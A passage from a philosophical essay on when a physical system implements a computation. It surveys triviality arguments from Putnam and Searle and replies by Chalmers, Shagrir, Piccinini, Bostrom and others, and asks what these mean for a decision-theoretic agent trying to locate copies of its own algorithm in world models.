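Curtis-Trudel argues that if the unlimited version is true, claims about implementation have almost no empirical content. To know that something implements merge sort, you would only need to know that it has enough states. You wouldn't need to know what it is made of, how its parts interact or even what the laws of nature are, and you could usually reach the answer without investigating the thing at all. The computational sciences would also be wrong to apply computational descriptions only to brains,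 laptops and a few other things.

These claims would be useless for prediction too. If you know which pathfinding algorithm a robot runs, you should be able to predict its route through an obstacle course. But if it runs every pathfinding algorithm, it runs some that would send it left and some that would send it right, so you can't predict which way it will go. After it finishes, you can always find an algorithm that fits its route, so your account of its past behaviour could never be wrong.

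If every physical system ran every algorithm, we couldn't explain a system's behavior by saying which algorithm it runs. For example, we might explain why a laptop is slow to sort a long list by saying that it uses selection sort, which repeatedly searches for the smallest remaining item. Selection sort's running time grows as n², where n is the length of the list, while merge sort's grows as n log n. For a thousand items, n² is a million and n log n is about ten thousand. But the explanation works only if the laptop isn't also running merge sort.

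We also use computation to explain differences between systems. People with healthy vision work out depth from the differences between what their two eyes see, which helps explain why they grasp objects better than people with certain brain injuries. Curtis-Trudel points out that this explains nothing if the injured brains, like rocks and pails of water, perform the same computation.

Not everyone thinks the conclusion is harmful. Schweizer accepts the simple mapping account and denies that it undermines the computational theory of mind. Curtis-Trudel argues that saying a system implements an algorithm can be informative relative to a chosen way of describing the system. But an agent that uses the simple mapping account to find itself has a more immediate problem.

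### An agent that every world contains

In Oesterheld's example, observing o ruled out three of five equally probable worlds. Suppose instead that the agent uses the simple mapping account, and that all five worlds contain systems with enough states. Then the rocks in the three worlds it ruled out also run its algorithm, and some of these runs include observing o. Every world is certain to contain an agent that observes o, so for each of them

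P(w | o) = (1 × 1/5) / (5 × 1/5) = 1/5.

The agent has learned nothing from o and would learn nothing from any other observation. Suppose we give Cai's grid enough fine structure to contain Cai. Both of Cai's hypotheses now describe worlds in which one Cai sees a yellow eighteenth patch and another sees a magenta one, so seeing the patch no longer helps Cai choose between them.

Weighting worlds by how many copies of the agent they contain would not fix this. For each way of cutting a system's history into n intervals, exactly one labelling of the intervals gives a particular run of n steps. A run that includes yellow therefore has as many copies as a run of the same length that includes magenta. Whatever colour the agent saw, it would favour worlds whose histories can be cut up in more ways.

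Its choices would be no better informed. Whichever action a it takes, every world contains an instantiation that observes o and takes that action. P(w | a, o) is therefore 1/5 for every world and every action. The sum that an EDT agent tries to maximise is then the same for every action, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

The agent could still use its existence to rule out worlds with too few states to supply the run, such as Cai's original grid, but it would learn nothing else about which world it is in. This doesn't prove that the simple mapping account is false, since a true account of implementation might be useless to agents. But an agent that hopes to learn which world it is in can't use the account as F, the function that finds an algorithm in a world model.

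F also wouldn't help find the agent within a world. Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that if Putnam is right, and the right computation is enough for a mind, each of our brains should have every possible mind at once. Similarly, F would locate the agent in every rock, along with every other agent.

### Are the rock's states unnatural?

A natural objection is that Putnam's groupings are arbitrary. State a combines four separate minutes of the rock's history that seem to have nothing in common except their label, whereas the bulb gives off no light in any of the lamp's dark states.

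Chalmers rejects Putnam's conclusion but doesn't rely on this objection, because he finds it hard to make precise. He sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He thinks the distinction must be objective if whether something has a mind is to be an objective matter. An agent has a similar reason to want an objective distinction, because its probabilities would otherwise depend on somebody's opinion about which states are natural.

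Real computers would often fail a requirement that all the physical states sharing a label have some simple physical property in common. Chalmers mentions virtual memory, which lets a computer keep the same item of data in different places at different times. The item might be an electric charge on a chip at one moment and a magnetised patch on a disk at another. "The stored bit is 1" then covers states that are about as different physically as the states of a rock at two different minutes.

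Another objection concerns when the labels are assigned. You can label the rock's states only once you know which states it goes through and have worked out ABABABA yourself, so you can't use the rock to find out what the automaton does. Shagrir reports that Copeland rules out labels assigned after the fact. This seems to explain why the rock is useless as a computer. But a world model describes a whole history at once, and an agent searching it for copies of itself can inspect all of that history before choosing any labels. For such an agent, the requirement would need to be restated so that it doesn't depend on when the labels are assigned.

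Philosophers are still trying to restrict the groupings. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, proposes a limit on which physical states can implement the same computational state. Matthias Scheutz, whose work Shagrir discusses, considers this kind of restriction more important than requirements about what a system would have done in other circumstances. He argues that without it, a simple, finite physical system might count as implementing an infinite computation. Chalmers instead thinks the main fault is that the rock matches the automaton on only one run, and might not have matched it if conditions had been slightly different.

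## Do causal and structural conditions exclude the false cases?

Chalmers tests whether a system implements a computation by asking what the system would have done if things had been different. He adds this test to the simple mapping account, finds systems that pass it without seeming to compute anything, and then strengthens the account again.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers calls his condition a strong conditional, meaning that a system in a state labelled P must go on to a state labelled with P's successor, no matter how it came to be in the first state. He compares this to a law of nature. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law of gravity.

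Putnam's rock does not meet this condition. Putnam built state b out of total states that the rock actually passed through, so if the air had been slightly warmer at 12:01, the rock might have been in neither a nor b. His labels also cover only the part of the automaton's table used in the run. If the table also has a rule that C leads to D, but the rock was never in C, his construction doesn't determine which physical state counts as C. We could pick one arbitrarily, but we would have no reason to expect D to follow it.

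Putnam had already answered a related demand, that the rock would not have gone into state b if it had not been in state a. Judging this requires deciding which situations that did not happen are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought similarity was too vague for that. Chalmers's condition does not depend on similarity, because it covers all, or at least most, situations in which the system is in state a.

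An agent can check strong conditionals if its world model includes laws. Cai's grid has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible arrangements, and its laws apply to all of them, including the thousands that never occur. A world model that only listed events would not support such conditionals.

In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz argues that a wall can meet a demand like this vacuously. He labels the state of the wall's surface at each step as the input the automaton receives at that step. If the input had been different, the same surface state would have had a different label, and the transition would still have matched the automaton's table. Chalmers's definition blocks this because it requires a single map to work for every input. Scheutz also points out that a PC stops working properly in a strong magnetic field, so real computers don't satisfy every such conditional either. Chalmers leaves room for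 an exception for extraordinary surroundings but does not say what counts as extraordinary.

Strong conditionals may also exclude too much. Suppose that the second agent in One Button Per World is exactly like you except for a cut wire in a circuit that neither of you ever uses. One line of your automaton's table is then false of that agent, so strictly speaking it does not instantiate you, and you should press the button. But it is hard to see how cutting an unused wire could stop it from observing o. Tim Maudlin raised a similar worry about consciousness in 1989, when he doubted that blocking an idle connection could change what a system experiences. Chalmers says the argument needs separate treatment.

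### A clock and a dial

Chalmers shows that if an automaton has no inputs, a system needs only a clock and a dial to satisfy all of the automaton's strong conditionals. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever its surroundings. The dial has many settings and stays at whichever one it is on. He thinks most physical systems contain both. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and Sprevak adds that we can always put a wristwatch inside the system.

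Take an automaton in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock states A, B, A, B. This leaves out C and D, so we start again with the dial at 2 and label the first clock state C.

| Dial setting | Clock state 1 | Clock state 2 | Clock state 3 | Clock state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | B |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |

Even if the dial stays at 1 forever, the system would have gone from C to D to A if the dial had been at 2 from the start, as the table requires. If the automaton had more unused states, we would use more dial settings. A clock that runs out has a last state with no successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

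The rock is therefore a counterexample again if it contains a clock and a dial. Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop, or one of several such paths, and he thinks this structure is too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it could not have responded differently to different events.

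### Recording the inputs

A clock and a dial cannot implement the parity automaton, which takes inputs. Suppose the clock's first state is EVEN. Its second state would have to be EVEN if the input was 0 and ODD if it was 1, but the clock goes into the same state either way.

A system can get round this by going into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Chalmers calls a part that does this an input memory, and a surface that gains a separate mark for each input would be enough. We then label each record of inputs with the state the automaton would be in after those inputs. For the parity automaton, the empty record is EVEN, 1 is ODD, 10 is ODD and 101 is EVEN. Whatever input comes next, the longer record has the label the table requires. This is also true of inputs that never arrive, so the strong conditionals hold.

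A dial again accounts for any states that no sequence of inputs reaches. Chalmers concludes that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output behaviour as the system.

A device that always outputs 0 can therefore implement his primality tester, which also outputs 0 whatever it finds. Suppose we attach a dial and a tape recorder to the device and give it the number 91 followed by a series of blanks. The tester would try divisors during those blanks, so we label the record "91, blank" as "has tried 2", "91, blank, blank" as "has tried 3", and so on until "has found the divisor 7". The outputs match because both machines output 0 at every step. The device satisfies the definition without dividing anything. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says we seem to have to accept it, unless some further condition on causal relevance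 can exclude the recorder.

Sprevak adds that if inputs and outputs don't have to be physical events of a particular kind, a thin boundary around a rock can supply them, because we can label the boundary's states as freely as Putnam labelled the rock's.

Describing systems as finite-state automata can leave out internal differences even when nothing records the inputs. By a known theorem, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour both implement a common simpler one. Suppose a creature's mind depends only on the simplest automaton that can produce its behaviour. Then two creatures that behave alike must have the same mind, whatever happens inside them. Chalmers says that to avoid this conclusion, we must either reject that supposition or stop basing theories of the mind on finite-state automata.

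### States with separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have parts. EVEN is a single label, but the state of a computer consists of the contents of many memory cells that affect one another. He defines a combinatorial-state automaton as one whose state is a list

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ],

where each entry has finitely many possible values. The table gives each entry's next value as a function of the whole previous list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton if

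1. each entry corresponds to a separate region of the system, with a map from the states of that region to the entry's values; and
2. the strong conditionals hold for every combination of values and inputs.

Two lamps can count button presses from zero to three and then start again. The right lamp changes at every press, and the left lamp changes only if the right one was lit. If we treat this counter as a finite-state automaton, it has four states, and a sheet of paper that gains a mark at each press could implement it. If we treat it as a combinatorial-state automaton, its state has two entries, and they cannot both depend on the marks on a single sheet.

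Suppose we use two sheets and add a mark to each at every press. The right sheet counts as lit when it has an odd number of marks. The left sheet counts as dark with 0 or 1 marks, lit with 2 or 3, dark with 4 or 5, and so on. This works as long as the sheets have the same number of marks.

But the strong conditionals also cover the case where the right sheet has one mark and the left sheet has none. The right lamp is lit and the left one is dark, so the count is 1. The next press should turn the right lamp off and the left one on. Instead, the left sheet gains its first mark and still counts as dark. What is on the right sheet cannot affect the left one.

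To fix this, each sheet would have to record what was on the other. Chalmers describes a version with three regions that contain the records a, b and c. When an input I arrives, every region changes to the combined record abcI. Each region's new state then determines the complete previous state and the input, so we can always give it the right label. But each step makes every record about three times as long, so after 100 steps a record is about 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original length.

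The same happens with any number of parts n. If each part has k possible values at one step, it needs kⁿ at the next and k^(n²) at the one after. The space needed to store one of k^m possible values is proportional to m, so each part has to grow by a factor of n at every step. An automaton complex enough to be the basis of a mind would have far more than three parts. Chalmers calculates that a false implementation of it would fill the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. The real pair of lamps never needs to grow, because it keeps no record of how it reached its present state.

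### Two gaps in the definition

Chalmers admits that these enormous systems are still logically possible, and that his definition wrongly counts them as implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or causally relevant states, but he doesn't work out either idea. He also considers accepting the systems as genuine implementations, because something so large might contain every computation, as Borges's Library of Babel contains every book.

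He is reasonably content with a definition that works for all physically possible systems. This would not be enough for an agent that doesn't yet know the laws of its world. In our universe, the volume within a distance r of a point grows roughly as r³, which is far too slow to make room for the false implementation. But if the cells of a cellular automaton branch like a tree, the number of cells within r steps grows exponentially. An agent considering such worlds could not assume that lack of space rules out the false cases.

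The other gap is that the definition excludes some real computers. In a computer with virtual memory, for example, an item of data has no region of its own. Chalmers suggests either making the independence requirement more flexible or using a two-stage definition. In the two-stage version, the computer implements a larger automaton that includes pointers to each item's location, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the original one.

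He can't simply drop the requirement of separate regions, because a single sheet of marks would then implement the two-lamp counter. We could define "left lamp lit" as having 2 or 3 marks, or 6 or 7, and so on. The list of entries would then add nothing to the finite-state version.

Shagrir mentions a stranger machine, which Christopher Moore described in 1990. A single particle bounces between mirrors, and its motion carries out the steps of a universal Turing machine. The binary digits of the particle's position encode the machine's tape. The particle obeys reliable laws, but the digits do not occupy separate regions, so an agent that ran on such a particle and used Chalmers's definition might not be able to find itself.

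### Sprevak's criticisms

Sprevak's objection about generality is that lists of parts lose distinctions, such as the one between a Turing machine's tape and its control mechanism. The objection also applies to how machines reach their data. To get from square 1 of its tape to square 15,000, a Turing machine has to pass every square in between, whereas any entry in Chalmers's list can affect any other immediately. The list may therefore compute the same function by a different method. We could add markings to the list to restore the lost distinctions, but other kinds of computer would need other markings, some of them incompatible.

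Miłkowski (2011) also objects to Chalmers's specifying all computations as combinatorial-state automata, though he largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that these automata don't represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful, because they can perform any computation in a single step. An agent's designers could add whatever markings its own algorithm needed, but the resulting rule would apply only to that agent.

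Sprevak also asks what kind of thing the map between physical and abstract states is. It might depend on minds, or it might require abstract objects such as automata to exist. The answer matters for a naturalistic theory of the mind, but an agent probably doesn't need it, because its program can check a map without settling whether automata exist.

Sprevak's most serious criticism is that Chalmers has not escaped the triviality arguments. We can rewrite a list as a single number. For example, [1, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3² = 18. Every combinatorial-state automaton therefore has a corresponding finite-state automaton, and only the requirement that the parts be independent distinguishes the two. Sprevak argues that parts can be independent without occupying separate regions. Radio signals at different frequencies can occupy the same space, and some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled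 through the same tube of mercury at different times.

He argues that requiring separate regions is not sufficient either. By Putnam's proof, each of several adjoining regions of a rock implements any finite-state automaton, and we can treat what happens at the borders as inputs and outputs between the regions. The whole rock then goes through the states of any combinatorial-state automaton, with each entry of the state in its own region.

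This seems right for a single run. Sprevak says that extending the result to strong conditionals is "not hard", but he does not show how, and the example of the two sheets of paper suggests that it is hard. If one region of the rock had been in a different state while its neighbour stayed the same, the neighbour might not have responded as the table requires. Chalmers's argument about growth applies to any attempt to guarantee the required response by labelling alone.

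Chalmers introduced automata with separate parts to avoid trivial implementations, and he thinks the separate parts prevent them even when the automata have no inputs. Brown argues that finite automata of this kind without inputs still have trivial implementations very similar to those Chalmers wanted to avoid.

Despite his criticisms, Sprevak thinks the requirement of independent parts contains an important truth about implementation. But it lacks an objective account of independence that is neither too strict nor too loose. He would explain independence in terms of what the parts represent, though he admits this raises further problems.

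### Several automata in one machine

Shagrir agrees that very few physical systems implement a complex combinatorial-state automaton, and in a later book he accepts Chalmers's notion of implementation as a necessary condition for physical computation. But he argues that we could build a machine that meets Chalmers's conditions for several complex automata at once.

His example starts with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Voltages are low below 2.5 volts, middle between 2.5 and 5, and high above 5. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high voltages count as 1, and OR if middle voltages count as 1 too.

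| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only high is 1 | If middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings satisfy the strong conditionals, and neither needs anything like Putnam's groupings, since each label covers a continuous range of voltages.

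Shagrir describes another gate whose output is low if either input is low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise. This gate computes AND on both readings. But when both inputs are 3 volts, it computes 0, 0 → 0 on one reading and 1, 1 → 1 on the other, so it implements the same automaton twice, in two different states. We could combine gates like these into a large machine that implements two different automata with the same number of gates, or two copies of one automaton.

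If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a machine could have two minds, one seeing a red ball while the other sees a blue one. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have two minds, and gives the example of a powerful computer running two AI programs. Shagrir thinks this possibility makes it doubtful that implementing the right automaton is enough.

An agent could still learn from its observations, because ordinary rocks aren't made of such gates. The probability of a world containing only rocks would drop to 0 after the agent observed o. But if a world contained one of Shagrir's machines, F might find two instantiations of the agent in the same hardware, only one of which observed o.

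Matthias Scheutz later proposed using an accepted physical theory, such as circuit theory, to fix the grouping of physical states in advance. This grouping determines an automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure, and the system implements only automata that are no more complex than this one. Shagrir replies that both AND and OR pass this test, because they are simplifications of the three-valued gate. Counting only the most complex automaton would exclude both, but it would also imply that you have no mind if some of your neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

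Shagrir also points out that computer scientists can choose a grouping based on what a machine is for, but a theory meant to explain minds cannot assume purposes. An agent considering unfamiliar laws has a similar difficulty, because it has no established circuit theory for them and may not know what anything in that world is for.

### Mechanisms and functions

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account defines a computer as a mechanism whose function, or purpose, is to manipulate certain states according to a rule. The rule depends only on how the states differ, and many different materials could reproduce those differences. On this account, a stomach does not compute, because its function depends on the chemistry of food. A rock does not compute either, because it doesn't have the function of following such a rule.

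According to Shagrir, Piccinini would choose between readings of the gate by looking at the task the mechanism performs in its surroundings. Those surroundings need not extend beyond a computer's keyboard and display, or an animal's sense organs and muscle fibres. For example, if the gate controls an arm that moves whenever the voltage is above 2.5 volts, we have a reason to count middle voltages as 1.

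Shagrir replies that the arm might move slightly at middle voltages and a lot at high ones. We could then group slight movement with either no movement or large movement, which would make both readings possible again. If we specify the output by its physical details instead, a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a person.

The mechanistic account would exclude many false cases under any physics, because it requires an organised system of parts. But an agent would have to recognise functions before it could recognise itself. If functions come from design or natural selection, the agent would have to look for designers or ancestors in a world model that describes only physical states. It would also ignore an exact duplicate of itself that had formed by chance, even though the duplicate would respond to every input as the agent does.

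In *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, Miłkowski favours including mechanisms in an account of physical computation, but thinks it is redundant to require that computation be independent of its material. Properties that don't depend on a particular material exist at every scale, and he doubts that they have a special role. He was responding to a book by Piccinini and Neal Anderson that he says tempered his optimism about mechanisms.

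### The robust mapping account

*Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises the account Anderson and Piccinini developed in their 2024 book. They still map physical states to computational states, but they restrict which physical states can share a label. Their main condition, physical-computational equivalence, requires the physical states to carry exactly the same information about the evolving computation as the computational states they map to.

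If information about earlier steps counts, this condition excludes input memories. Suppose the parity automaton started in EVEN and has received three inputs. If the physical record is 101, you can infer that the automaton went from EVEN to ODD, stayed in ODD and returned to EVEN. You couldn't infer this from knowing only that it is now in EVEN, so the record carries more information about the computation than its label does. The condition excludes the clock and dial for the same reason. When the clock is in state 3 and the dial is at 2, the label is A, but you can also infer from the physical state that the system was in C two steps earlier.

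The condition also seems to exclude both readings of Shagrir's first gate. If only high voltages count as 1, low and middle outputs both mean 0. But we can infer from a low output that both inputs were 0, and we can't infer this from the label 0. If middle voltages also count as 1, the same problem arises with a high output, which occurs only when both inputs were 1. Only a three-valued description could meet the condition. This would support Anderson and Piccinini's claim that physical computation is objective and determinate, but Shagrir's objection about neurons with three stable states would then apply.

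Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out both unlimited and limited pancomputationalism. They also suggest adding it to more specialised accounts, including mechanistic ones. A mechanistic account could then use functions to pick out the relevant systems, and equivalence to exclude arbitrary groupings of their states.

*Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism* questions whether we need a single line between legitimate and illegitimate computational descriptions. It compares computation to counting, where the number of things we find depends on which concept we count under, and we can choose the concept that suits our purpose. Scientists may be able to choose computational descriptions in the same way. An agent has less freedom, because its choice of description could change which worlds it considers possible.

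Physical-computational equivalence suits unfamiliar physics better than most other conditions, because it doesn't mention keyboards, functions or regions of space. But information depends on a range of alternatives, so if a world model describes only one history, the agent has to decide which other histories to compare it with and how probable each one is.

It also has to specify which physical details belong to the system. Suppose the button on the bedside lamp wears down slightly with each press. The wear records the number of presses, so the lamp's physical state, including the wear, carries more information than EVEN or ODD. To count the lamp as a parity automaton, we have to leave the wear out of its state.

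In some worlds this would be a problem for almost any program. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, the complete state of the world at any moment determines its entire past. A program that overwrites a memory cell loses the old value, but the surroundings still contain some trace of it. An agent that overwrites its own memory could locate itself in such a world only if its physical state excluded those traces, so F would also need a rule for separating an agent from its surroundings.

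## When a system does compute, is there one right answer to what it computes?

Even if some condition rules out every rock, pail and wall as a computer, an agent searching a world model for itself still has to work out what each real computer computes. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. In Curtis-Trudel's version of this example, high is 5 volts and low is 0 volts.

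Both readings satisfy Chalmers's strong conditionals, because the circuit would respond correctly to every combination of inputs. Restricting how voltages are grouped doesn't single one out either, because both readings use the same groups and differ only in how they label them. Shagrir's gates, by contrast, were ambiguous because a middle range of voltages could be grouped with either the high or the low ones. Anderson and Piccinini's condition also seems to allow both readings, since each voltage has its own label either way and so carries exactly the information that the label does.

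In a larger circuit, swapping the labels can change the arithmetic. A half adder, for example, adds two one-digit binary numbers and gives a two-digit answer. Its left output is high when both inputs are high, and its right output is high when exactly one is.

| Input voltages | Output voltages | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
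| low, high | low, high | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| high, low | low, high | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
| high, high | high, low | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

With high as 0, the circuit adds the numbers and then adds 1. The same is true of a circuit that adds two n-digit binary numbers x and y. Swapping every digit of x turns it into 2ⁿ − 1 − x, so the answer becomes

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) − [(2ⁿ − 1 − x) + (2ⁿ − 1 − y)] = x + y + 1.

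### Two calculators

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar case. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that differs only in printing a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in that country write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

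MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about whether the algorithms are the same. He generalises this to all physical processes, saying that which algorithm a process implements depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.

MacAskill is criticising functional decision theory, under which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your algorithm wherever it runs. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates you. Under the theory, you should take one box if the simulation runs your algorithm and both if it doesn't. According to MacAskill, whether the simulation runs your algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read its symbols. He also points out that if implementation requires only a suitable map, some part of the US economy might happen to share your algorithm's structure. You would then have to choose as if you were setting the behaviour of that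 part of the economy too.

The calculator example may be less damaging than MacAskill suggests. Anyone who knows that one calculator prints 5 can work out that the other prints −5, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, if a predictor knows that its machine prints 0 where you would print 1, the money will still match your choice. An agent that only wants to know what varies with its decision could perhaps ignore the difference in notation. The example doesn't establish MacAskill's view that the same indeterminacy would affect any account of when one algorithm's output depends on another's.

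Notation matters more for an agent trying to learn which world it is in. To find out whether a world contains an agent that has observed o, it has to know whether a particular wire in some machine carries a 1 or a 0.

### Can the surroundings settle it?

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that a machine's interaction with its surroundings can't single out one computation. If they are right, we can't settle what the foreign calculator computes in the natural way, by looking at how its users treat its minus signs.

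Hemmo and Shenker begin with a modest version of Putnam's result. Some systems complex enough to compute implement several computations during the same physical process, whichever of the usual conditions we add to the simple mapping account. They regard this as uncontroversial and trace it to statistical mechanics, which relates the behaviour of large systems to that of their particles.

A system's microstate is its exact physical state. A macrovariable, such as volume or voltage, describes the microstate only partially, so many microstates can share the same value. There are infinitely many macrovariables, and none has a special status in the laws of physics. Engineers build a computer by making one set of macrovariables follow the steps of a program. But as the microstate changes, the other macrovariables change too, and some of those may follow the steps of other programs.

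If we connect the computer to a measuring device that responds only to voltage, voltage seems to be the right macrovariable, at least relative to the device, but that depends on which of the device's own many macrovariables matters. Electromagnetic forces may link one of them to the computer's voltage, while gravity links another to some other feature of the computer. If we use a second device to decide which one matters, the same question arises about the second device.

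The argument also applies to brains. One proposal is that a brain's computation depends on the nerve signals that move the muscles, because those signals produce behaviour. Hemmo and Shenker reply that this assumes that behaviour, as we ordinarily describe it, is the right macrovariable. If we grant that, they say, the proposal becomes behaviourism, because Putnam showed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. This last step is weaker than the regress because it relies on the simple mapping account, which they adopt as a working hypothesis. Chalmers's requirements of separate regions and strong conditionals would rule out most of the implementations that account allows.

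Their own solution is to identify each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state. If one macrovariable of your brain is your experience, the regress stops there, and the computation you see your laptop performing is the one linked to that macrovariable. But mental states then depend on physical kinds rather than computation, so a physically very different system couldn't share them. An agent looking for itself under unfamiliar physics can't accept this restriction, because it would rule out in advance every world that lacks those physical kinds. Bensinger's problem also arises for an agent that has no experiences.

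### Fractions of a copy

Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) describes machines where it is clear which program is running but not how many copies of it are running. He assumes that a digital computer running a suitable program would have conscious experiences, and asks what happens when the program is run twice.

He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Counting the experiences as one would also weaken the evidence we get from measurements. Suppose the universe is so big that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, but a few observers will measure 3.1 by mistake. Our own reading of 2.7 is good evidence because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences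 counted only once, this difference in frequency would disappear.

To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of copper wires lengthwise. He first pictures a plane running along the middle of each wire, with no current crossing it. He then puts a thin sheet of insulation in the plane, and finally moves the two halves far apart. Picturing a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates things that already work independently, so the duplication must happen when he inserts the insulation. Until then, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half could respond to different inputs on its own.

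But we can add the insulation gradually. If we split each gate but rejoin its two halves immediately, we duplicate only single operations, which are too simple to produce an experience. If the halves stay apart for longer, some parts of the experience occur twice and others once. Alternatively, we could put insulation everywhere that lets a signal through with probability P at any moment. The system is one computer if P is 1 and two if P is 0. Bostrom thinks that if P is in between, the number of experiences may not be a whole number.

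A similar puzzle arises for a single machine with unreliable parts. If an AND gate gives the right output 99% of the time, a program that needs a thousand AND operations will run without error about once in 23,000 attempts. When it does, has the machine implemented the program?

Bostrom's answer depends on why the gates are unreliable. Suppose each gate has a reliable core that a chance device sometimes disables. The machine implemented the program if no core was disabled, but only mimicked it if some were and the outputs came out right by luck. If the gates have no reliable core, we can imagine a series of machines with slightly less reliable gates each time, ending with gates whose outputs have nothing to do with their inputs. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience suddenly vanishes at some point in the series. He suggests that its quantity declines smoothly, so that a machine might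 produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. He also considers the view that there is no definite answer.

Fractional copies would let an agent turn degrees of implementation into probabilities. Suppose w₄ contains a computer with leaky insulation that counts as 1.5 copies, and w₅ contains an ordinary one that counts as 1. An agent that weights worlds by how many copies of itself they contain would give w₄ a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. But Bostrom provides no formula for converting a leak or an error rate into a number like 1.5, and an agent would need one to use his suggestion.

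### Several answers, each of them objective

Chalmers doesn't think these cases threaten the objectivity of implementation in general. He expects most physical systems to implement more than one automaton. Every system implements an automaton with only one state, and a single computer can run several programs at once. An observer can choose which description to use, but that choice doesn't affect whether a description is true. Since he accepts that one machine can have two minds, he suggests ascribing each mind to a pair made up of a system and an automaton.

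This suits an agent that is looking for itself. F can return every pair of a region and a labelling under which that region implements the agent's algorithm, so it doesn't have to identify the one thing that a machine computes. The regress that Hemmo and Shenker describe matters less for this purpose, because it arises only if we require a single preferred computation.

But the agent has to say which automaton it is, and it can describe itself at many levels of detail. The two lamps that count button presses from zero to three also implement the parity automaton, if we ignore the left lamp. So any system that implements the counter also implements the parity automaton, though the reverse isn't true. In general, the less detail the agent includes in its description of itself, the more instantiations it will find.

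Curtis-Trudel mentions the instruction set, a level of description that computer engineers use. It lists the basic operations a chip can perform, but not how the hardware performs them. Suppose the second agent in One Button Per World runs your source code on a chip with a different instruction set. It runs the same program as you but carries out different instructions. Both facts are objective, but they don't determine whether that agent counts as you when you decide whether to press the button.

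### Who assigns the symbols?

Searle holds that computation is not an intrinsic property of physical systems. Schweizer (2012) explains in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes* that, on Searle's view, observers project computational descriptions onto physical systems according to their interests and goals. We could interpret a stomach's inputs, internal processing and outputs as a code, but nobody concludes that the stomach thinks.

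Chalmers replies that Searle's wall would almost certainly fail the strong conditionals, so observers can't project any computation they like onto it. This answers Searle's claim about the wall, but the AND/OR circuit passes every test Chalmers sets. Once we decide that 5 volts means 1, nobody's interests affect whether the circuit computes AND. But Searle could say that somebody still had to decide, and that the circuit's physics would have been the same if they had decided otherwise.

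Others have continued to defend similar views. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, compares computational descriptions to maps. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) argues that a computer can't have unambiguous thoughts, even about a number. He says that what we believe it computes is our own convention, which seems objective only because we anchor it in the user interface. The half adder illustrates this ambiguity, since outputs of low and high mean 1 on one convention and 2 on the other.

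If computation needs an observer, the agent might be that observer, since it already examines the world models and could apply its own conventions to the machines in them. But nothing in Searle's view makes one convention better than another. In Oesterheld's example, w₄ and w₅ each contain an agent that observes o, and w₄ is the better world. If the agent adopts a convention on which the machine in w₅ has observed something else, it will be certain that it lives in w₄. It would have made no error in its calculation, and if conventions are arbitrary, its choice of convention would not be wrong either.

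### Fifty-two cards or one pack

Curtis-Trudel accepts that computational descriptions depend on a convention but denies that this makes them trivial. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If you hand someone a pack of playing cards and ask "how many?", the answer is 52 if you mean cards and 1 if you mean packs. Once you say which you mean, only one answer is right.

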